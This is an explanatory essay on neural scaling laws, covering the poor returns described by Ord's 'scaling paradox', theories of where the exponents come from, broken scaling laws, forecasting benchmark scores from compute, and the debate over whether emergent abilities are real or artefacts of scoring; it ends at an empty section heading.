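The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "scaling paradox" for the fact that scaling has produced impressive systems even though the laws that inspired it describe very poor returns. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Under the 2020 law for compute, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so a 10% gain in accuracy takes almost seven times the compute. The required data and parameters grow as roughly the 11th and 13th powers. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow faster than the third power or so.

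The charts in the 2020 paper look more encouraging because both axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit the curve, so a very shallow slope fills the plot. Ord estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under the 2020 law, each of those increases would lower the loss by about 19%. He writes that in most fields, people who had to multiply their inputs like this to get a visible improvement would conclude that their approach was failing.

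Ord's numbers depend on his measure of accuracy. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, no amount of compute can halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because half of that is well below E. Halving only the part of the loss above E takes about 100 times the compute with the published constants and about 50 times with the refitted ones.

Equal reductions in loss can produce unequal gains in usefulness. If a translation program makes a serious mistake in one contract out of five, a lawyer has to check every contract. If it makes one in 5,000, the client may stop paying for checks, and the program becomes worth far more. A reduction in loss can also add no usefulness, as when a chatbot that already spells perfectly learns to predict spelling with more confidence.

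Ord accepts much of this. He writes that financial returns might grow quickly even though loss falls slowly, and that the early enthusiasts saw how much room there was to increase spending. If each model earns enough to pay for the next, developers can keep going until they run short of something other than money. Ord's argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats a straight line on a logarithmic chart as a sign of efficiency. But we can't use it to predict when developers will stop, because that depends on how much each reduction in loss is worth to them.

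Ord also argues that better algorithms have only reduced the compute needed for each level of quality, without slowing how fast that requirement grows as quality improves. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest an exception. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so the switch to transformers seems to have improved the exponent as well. Ord allows that a future discovery could also improve it. Humans learn from far less text than language models do, so a method with better returns may be possible.

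### Where the exponents come from

If the exponents depend mainly on the model's design, researchers might improve them, but if they come from the structure of language, returns from pretraining may stay slow. Hoffmann and colleagues measured exponents but did not explain their size. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it is still unclear why loss follows a power law at all.

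Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an explanation for the case where data is the only limit. It uses two measurable properties of a collection of text. The first is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance. The word "umbrella" makes "rain" more likely a few words later, but has less influence 50 words later. They find that this connection weakens roughly as n^(−β), where n is the distance in tokens. (This β is unrelated to the one in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.) The second is how much a longer context helps. As a reader sees more of the preceding text, uncertainty about the next token falls towards a limit, and the remaining gap shrinks as n^(−γ).

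The derivation then takes three steps:

1. A sample of P tokens contains random noise of about P^(−1/2). A model can detect a connection at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than the noise.
2. The longest distance the model can use therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss above the floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. The predicted exponent for a collection of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Ten times as much text should remove about 35% of the avoidable loss on the stories and 28% on the articles. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on both collections, the loss fell at close to the predicted rates.

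Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust the exponents to match those results, which makes the agreement impressive. But the prediction still depends partly on trained models. Counting every possible context is infeasible, so they estimated γ from the losses of their largest training runs and checked that different designs gave similar values. The experiments also covered distances of only a few tens of tokens. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism controls their loss.

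Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep networks may share an exponent set by the dataset and differ only in the constant in front of it. Among such networks, a better design would need less data to reach any given loss, but the returns from adding data would diminish just as fast. The researchers do not call this a limit on all methods, and on simplified artificial data a different type of network has already learned faster than transformers. Their theory predicts how fast the loss approaches the floor, but not the floor's height, which has to be measured.

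### Whether a bend shows in advance

All of these formulas assume that the curve keeps its shape. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their results, which they left for later work. When they drew separate straight lines through the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the points on their best-loss curve, the lines led to different predictions.

Caballero and colleagues' 2022 paper introduced a formula for curves that bend, the broken neural scaling law. It joins several power laws smoothly together. With a single bend, or break, it is:

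y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error or loss, x is the quantity being scaled, and a is the floor. The break is at x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. Well below the break, the last bracket is almost 1, and the distance from the floor falls with exponent c₀. Well above the break, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. Improvement speeds up after the break if c₁ is positive and slows if it is negative.

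The table shows how far the curve departs from its old trend when c₁ is 1. A value of 0.50 means the distance from the floor is half what the old trend would give.

| Scale, relative to the break | Sharp break, f = 0.1 | Gradual break, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.0000 | 0.91 |
| One half | 0.9999 | 0.67 |
| At the break | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Twice | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Someone with data up to half the scale of the break could predict the gradual bend, but they would need measurements accurate to one part in 10,000 to predict the sharp one.

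Caballero and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. The researchers then simulated noise-free data, as if they could average over infinitely many runs, and still needed points up to about 415. They conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

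The formula did well on less extreme cases. It extrapolated best on 69% of image-recognition tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next-best formula was best on 14% and 10%. These comparisons come from the people who proposed the formula. For language-model loss, a plain power law plus a constant was often nearly as good. On one model with 453 million parameters, the typical errors were 0.07% for the plain formula and 0.06% for the broken one. Loss has so far changed much more smoothly than skill at particular tasks, which makes a sudden bend in loss less likely, though not impossible.

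In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues extend the approach to several inputs that change at once, such as parameters, text and training steps. On DeepMind's own data, their formula predicted the loss of unseen runs with a typical error of about 0.4%, compared with about 1.7% for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. An error of 1.7% on a loss near 2 is roughly 0.03, close to half the reduction in loss that Chinchilla would get from ten times the compute.

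Prediction was still limited in an experiment with more inputs, where a network had to find which 4 of 40 binary inputs determined the answer. The network made no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. The unified formula predicted the later improvement, but a noise-free simulation again showed that such predictions require some of the fitted points to be near each break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes methods that return a single best curve, because extrapolations from such fits are inherently uncertain.

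Other researchers now use both formulas as baselines, usually extrapolating only a short way. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot will observe next, fits the formulas to models with up to 2 billion parameters and tests them on models with 4 billion and 8 billion. Forecasts of AI progress often need to extrapolate much further. A developer whose loss has fallen smoothly in every run up to 10²⁶ FLOP still can't rule out a sharp bend at 10²⁷, towards either a plateau or faster improvement.

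## Predicting task scores from training compute

A developer that can forecast its next model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. Many researchers predict the loss from training compute using a scaling law, then predict a task score from the loss using a curve fitted to existing models. Either prediction can be wrong, and the second step can magnify errors from the first.

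### Where the error enters

For the second step, researchers often use a logistic curve, because scores start near chance and level off near a maximum. Suppose a model's score on a set of coding problems is 1/(1 + e^(20(L − 1.9))), where L is its loss. If the scaling law predicts a loss of 1.90, the forecast score is 50%. If the loss is actually 1.87, the model solves 65% of the problems. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is typically off by about 0.03 when it predicts the loss of unseen runs. The same error changes the score less near the top of the curve, where a forecast of 95% would become a result of 97%.

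Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied the first step. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. When they tried 4 combinations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A developer who tunes too little will therefore tend to underestimate the small models and overestimate the gain from scale.

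Careful tuning does not make long extrapolations reliable. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but then spread apart, with very different estimates of the irreducible loss. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two transformer designs. The design that was worse at every tested size would eventually overtake the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but never if they shared one.

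The second step, predicting task scores from loss, adds its own error even when the loss is exactly right. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used logistic curves to predict scores on 66 tasks from each model's true loss. The predictions were still off by 3.6 percentage points on average.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. Shortly after training began, the company very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, using runs that had taken at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute.

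OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a test in which models write Python functions. Here it skipped the loss and extrapolated directly from compute, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's. It fitted this formula:

−mean of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

In this formula, C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

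The method works only for problems that small models sometimes solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and a very low one is hard to measure. That is presumably why OpenAI left out the hardest problems. If no current model has ever completed a particular cyberattack, for example, forecasters have no pass rates to extrapolate.

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict and gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains how it works. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its expected value. In the examples it sees first, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The final question breaks this pattern. For example, someone pays $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100 and loses. The bet was worth taking, but a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes will get it wrong.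 Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have led to a prediction that GPT-4 would fail.

### Why the loss doesn't settle the score

On multiple-choice tests, part of the problem is the scoring. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from a model's probabilities to its score, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. It has three stages:

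1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could have written next.
2. The scorer discards everything except the listed answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The model gets the point if the correct answer has the highest probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first stage, but for only 40% after the second. The third stage weakened the correlation further.

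Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from compute because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4. If the other three answers get 0.2 each, the model is right, but if one of them gets 0.6, it is wrong. A bigger model might raise the correct answer to 0.45 but also raise a wrong answer to 0.5, and so miss a question that a smaller model got right. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong answer too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. They also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, but it did not restore the link between score and compute.

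This explanation doesn't cover tests without listed answers, such as HumanEval, and irregular results are common on other kinds of task too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and co-authors. Scores followed a simple curve as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily to fit, or showed no trend. The 39% excludes tasks with sudden jumps, so it understates how often a lower loss brings a better score.

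The 2025 paper also shows that seemingly minor choices, such as which text researchers use to measure loss, can change the results. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one web collection improved sooner than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on web text, but later when they measured it on program code. Two research groups also got different trends on three of the ten tasks they had in common. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve, though the groups had offered different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how people run the tests, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques might remove it.

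### Simple laws under controlled conditions

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much more regular results. At Apple, they carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted a formula much like OpenAI's:

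−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. The formula gives an S-shaped curve when Q is plotted against the logarithm of compute. The researchers fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The error was largest for grade-school mathematics, at 5.6 points.

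Krajewski and colleagues also compared this direct forecast with the two-step one. The direct forecast had an average relative error of about 2%, while two versions of the two-step forecast had errors of 6% to 7%. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies.

The study by Krajewski and colleagues differs from the 2025 work by Lourie and colleagues in ways that make scores easier to predict. Its main results come from models with one design and one mixture of training text, whereas Lourie and colleagues combined models trained on several collections. Krajewski and colleagues also chose twelve established benchmarks and fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which removes the flat, noisy part of each curve. The formula allows an S-shape, which Lourie and colleagues count as irregular when the rise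 is steep. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at single questions, while Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores on whole benchmarks, where a general improvement can outweigh erratic results on individual questions.

Whether task scores improve predictably with compute depends on the training data. The Apple models trained only on web text still improved predictably on eight benchmarks, but they did no better than chance on code and mathematics.

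The formula can't tell us where scores will stop, because it assumes that they approach 100%. Krajewski and colleagues say so, and offer a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain mistakes. The table compares two invented curves, with ceilings of 100% and 80%. Both give the same scores at today's compute and at a tenth of it.

| Compute, relative to today | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 80% |
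|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 18% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 6.7 | 62% | 60% |
| 100 | 76% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 77% |

The longest extrapolation the Apple team tested was to 6.7 times today's compute. At that point, the curves differ by about 2 points, which is no larger than the team's average error, so a forecast can pass this test even if its ceiling is wrong by 20 points.

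### The best score a compute budget can buy

Most models in use are trained further after pretraining, which can change their scores a lot. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after this further training. They used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 new evaluations of openly available models from 2022 to 2026. Many of these models are modified versions of the same base models, such as Llama and Qwen, and have very different scores despite sharing the same pretraining compute.

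For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fitted a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should not exceed. They used quantile regression, because an ordinary fit would run through the middle of the scores. In their version, a model one point above the curve adds 49 times as much to the penalty as a model one point below, so the total penalty is lowest when about 2% of the models lie above the curve. They did not use the single best score because it depends on how many people have tried and may be a fluke. One modified Llama model with a billion parameters scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate that case, but they mention leaked test questions as a possible cause of such high scores.

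The boundary is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute:

q = y₀ + H/(1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is log₁₀ of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest value and y₀ + H is the ceiling. The constants a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply.

To test whether the boundaries hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and tested it on the next, using only amounts of compute found in both periods. The scores in the table come from a separate fit that ignores release dates.

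| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Boundary in later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Rose at first |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam-style knowledge questions | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 54% | Kept rising |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% | Stable |

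"Stable" means that the share of later models under the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test can detect a boundary that is too low but can hardly detect one that is too high, because if no later model reaches the boundary, the share is 100% and the error is still only 2 points. Zhang and colleagues also compared the penalty from one period to the next, which is a better check for boundaries that are too high. The penalty was steady on the same four benchmarks. In a further test on models released up to March 2026, the old boundaries mostly held, with mathematics again the main exception. The gains in mathematics came mostly from models with a lot of pretraining compute.

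Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaling has two kinds of limit. On some tasks, models of a given size soon reach a stable ceiling that only larger models get past. On others, the ceiling for a given size rises over time. In their example of models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on MMLU-Pro is 52% in the latest data, and larger models keep a clear lead. On MATH Level 5, it is 94%, up from 3% in the earliest data.

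This is partly because later training helps more on some tests than on others. Models fresh from pretraining already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so later training adds little, but they start far below it on MATH Level 5. A small model may not be able to store all the facts needed for a knowledge test, but it can still learn to work through a calculation.

Leaked questions could also have raised the mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the AIME 2025 competition did better on its questions than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would suggest. Among 90 models, they found a small advantage that could easily be chance. But all 90 came out after MATH-500, so the comparison could not detect leaks from that test.

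The mathematics results show why a fitted ceiling depends on current training recipes. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining compute. The table, which mixes old and new recipes, puts the boundary for that budget at 54%, but the latest models of that size can reach about 94%. A ceiling fitted to the early scores would have reflected what developers knew how to do at the time. Even the limit on MMLU-Pro has moved, since the same analysis puts the 13-billion-parameter boundary at 15% at the start of the data. Zhang and colleagues say that a new kind of recipe or architecture could raise any of the boundaries. Their method would detect this only after too many new models had exceeded the old curve.

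### How far ahead these forecasts reach

Hu and colleagues tried to improve the second step by replacing the logistic curve with a neural network. Its inputs are the model's task scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens, which keep information that the average loss hides. They trained the network on 144 training runs, then used it to forecast the rest of new runs from the first fifth. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic curves, even though only the curves used the true later losses. A version given past scores but no loss information still beat the logistic curves on nine of the ten benchmarks reported separately, which suggests that a task's past scores often predict its later scores better than the loss does.

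This predictor can't forecast a model whose training has not started, and the largest model in the test had 12 billion parameters. The predictor and the Apple formula were both shown to be accurate only on extrapolations of less than tenfold. OpenAI's thousandfold forecast is encouraging, but it covered one company's training recipe and a selected set of problems.

Averages are also easier to forecast than single tasks. The 46 tasks on which Lourie and colleagues found so much irregularity come from a single study. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, that study found clearer trends after combining results across dozens of benchmarks. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues broke down the scores on their six benchmarks into underlying factors, three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with pretraining compute. Compute is therefore a better guide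 to a model's overall performance than to a particular skill, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw.

The training recipe also has to stay the same, especially the data. In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. In their own experiments, two transformer designs followed a common trend on several simple tasks. Changing the pretraining data breaks this relationship between loss and ability. A developer deciding whether to spend five times as much on an existing recipe can therefore forecast its average score reasonably well. Forecasting scores for 2030 would also require predicting which recipes developers will be using by then.

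## Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's coding scores because much smaller models already solved some of the problems. On other tasks, small models all do no better than guessing, but a larger model does well. Anyone who extrapolated the small models' scores on those tasks would have predicted no progress.

### What counts as emergent

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and infer that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' performance. This doesn't strictly follow, because small models may be making progress that their scores don't show. Much of the later dispute is about this possibility.

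Most of the examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" use few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples in its input and gets no further training. One task tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters).

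Another task, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Two years later, Google's PaLM beat chance without that redesign, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

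The compute at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. Wei and colleagues count 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, even though the PaLM model used less compute. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. The tasks come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that performance on most BIG-Bench tasks improved smoothly with model size.

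A model's score on one task can jump with scale while its average loss changes slowly and smoothly, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that developers can predict a large model's overall loss but not its specific abilities. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the model with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues think the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities encourages developers to pay for larger models whose effects they cannot foresee. They also think important abilities will probably appear while the loss is approaching its floor.

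### The mirage objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their derivation starts from a loss that falls smoothly as models grow:

1. If a model's loss on a token is ℓ, it gives the correct token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ).
2. The correct answer is L tokens long, and the scorer gives a point only if every token is right.
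3. If mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of a point is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L.

The table shows the result for an answer with ten steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
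| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising the accuracy on each part of a ten-part answer from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two mistakes on average and raises the all-or-nothing score by less than 3 percentage points. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes two mistakes on average, but raises the score by 32 points.

Small tests can make an ability seem to appear more suddenly than it does. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly has about a 90% chance of getting none right on a 100-question test, so it looks unable to do the task. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. Large gaps between model sizes can also make a gradual rise look like a jump. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which leaves a 26-fold gap between the last two.

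To test the argument, the researchers had these models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. All-or-nothing scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when scored by the number of changes needed to correct each answer. When tested on more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Scores also fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

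Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at a published list of jumps on BIG-Bench. Over 92% of the jumps appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and the usual rule for multiple-choice questions. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. Finally, they created an "emergent" ability on purpose. They trained image networks whose average error fell smoothly with size, but the number of images that a network reproduced to within a fixed error jumped.

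Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation is a simplification, because it treats mistakes as independent. In fact, an error in carrying a digit often spoils the next digit too. When mistakes cluster like this, a model gets whole answers right more often than p^L predicts. The researchers conclude only that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages, and they allow that language models may still have real ones.

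### Replies to the objection

Wei replied, according to Quanta Magazine, that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. If a program gets nine of the ten digits of an account number right, the money still goes to the wrong place. So the jump in usefulness is real, even if accuracy on each digit rose steadily. This supports the claim that the ability appears suddenly, but not that it is unpredictable. If accuracy on each digit rises smoothly, a forecaster can extrapolate it to calculate when whole answers will start to be correct.

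That calculation is hard in practice. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell in small models while their scores stayed near chance. The models were improving before their scores did, but the researchers couldn't use this to predict where the scores would rise.

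Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta that some jumps remain even on tasks with a single step or under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuous changes in small models, using continuous measures of what happens inside them. The mirage argument therefore explains many published jumps, probably including most in arithmetic, but not all of them.

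### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a sudden change that remained under smoother measures. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training on twelve sets of tasks. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size.

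On eight of the sets, including reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Their scores then climbed gradually rather than jumping, but nobody could have predicted the climb from the flat scores before it.

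On the exam questions, the probability that models gave to the correct answer also stayed at chance level until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, as expected if the mirage argument is right, but Du and colleagues explain that this improvement was misleading. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options, so lower is better. Giving each of four options a probability of 25% earns a score of 0.75. Before the threshold, the models' scores only fell towards 0.75, because the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers. They still did no better than guessing. LaMDA's smoothly improving Brier scores might have hidden a similar threshold.

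Du and colleagues combine the threshold with a scaling law to find the size at which an ability should appear. If the amount of text is fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss of an unlimited model trained on that text and N₀ is a constant. An ability with a loss threshold of η then requires at least this many parameters:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The required number of parameters grows quickly as the threshold η approaches L∞. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34, a threshold 0.01 above L∞ requires about 870 times as many parameters as one 0.1 above it. If the threshold is below L∞, no number of parameters is enough, and the developer needs more text or a better method.

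Scaling could stop short of an ability in this way, but nobody knows an ability's threshold before some model crosses it. The loss threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to other models either, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues warn that larger models are not guaranteed to cross any new thresholds.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

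The loss falls smoothly with scale, even if individual abilities appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the smooth curve is an average over many small jumps. In their model, knowledge comes in separate pieces that a network has either learned or not, and the network learns the most frequently useful pieces first.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that the share of predictions that depend on the kth piece of knowledge or skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Once the network has learned the first n pieces, the share that depend on pieces it still lacks is roughly proportional to n^(−α). The loss above its floor therefore falls as a power law, even though the network learns each piece abruptly.

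Learning a rare piece takes more text, because each piece has to appear a certain number of times before the network learns it. If α is 0.4, the 10,000th piece is 25 times rarer than the 1,000th, so learning it takes 25 times as much text.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. For each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others, and their frequencies again followed a power law, with α at 0.4. Small networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while their average loss fell smoothly.

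The theory fits real text less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia language models on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss fell at a single model size, but more often it fell at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens takes several pieces of knowledge, which a model acquires at different scales.

If they are right, someone who extrapolates the loss can estimate roughly how much more a larger model will learn, but not what it will learn. Predicting that also requires knowing how often each skill is useful in the training text. A missing skill may simply be rare, in which case the developer could make it appear at a smaller scale by adding examples. A skill that is not useful anywhere in the training text would not appear at any scale.

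### Luck in a single training run

Most scaling curves show one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small transformers with hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

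At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. With one run per size, some seeds produced a sudden jump and others a steady rise. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, scoring each answer by its highest loss on any token.

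They also found a real minimum size for learning the skill. No model with a single layer learned to add the longer numbers, however wide it was. Runs first succeeded at three layers, but success became the most common result only at larger sizes. The visible jump therefore appeared at a larger size than the smallest at which models could learn the skill.

Repeating this with large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took existing Qwen2.5 models, reset their final layers to random values 80 times, and trained them further on news articles and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One scored near zero because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or higher.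 This shows that luck can affect whether a model learns the format of a test. It's weaker evidence about harder skills, or about models trained from scratch at the largest scale.

Developers usually can't afford to repeat their largest training run. If 30% of runs at some size would produce a model with a certain skill, a developer that trains only one model has a 70% chance of getting one without the skill, and may wrongly conclude that the model is too small to learn it.

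### Fine-tuning as an early warning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, in this case on examples of the task to be forecast. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) relies on the fact that fine-tuning shifts the scale at which models begin to beat chance. Small models that fail when given only a few examples may succeed after fine-tuning, which suggests that larger models will soon succeed without it.

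This method predicted the point of emergence using models trained with as little as a quarter of the FLOP needed to reach it. If the compute used in a developer's largest training run grows fourfold a year, that gives about a year's warning. PaLM succeeded on Word in Context with about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3, so a fourfold warning might not have been enough.

The paper leaves open why the method works. Fine-tuning could speed up a change inside the model, or it could bring out an ability the model already has. The method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent over a long series of actions.

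More recent forecasting methods address part of the problem. The neural network that Hu and colleagues built in 2026 can forecast scores on tasks that were not in its own training data, with a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual results, so its uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. But it can forecast a model's scores only once that model's training is under way. Caballero and colleagues developed their unified formula partly to predict new abilities, though it too can miss a sharp bend far beyond the data.

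### Scores that fall and then recover

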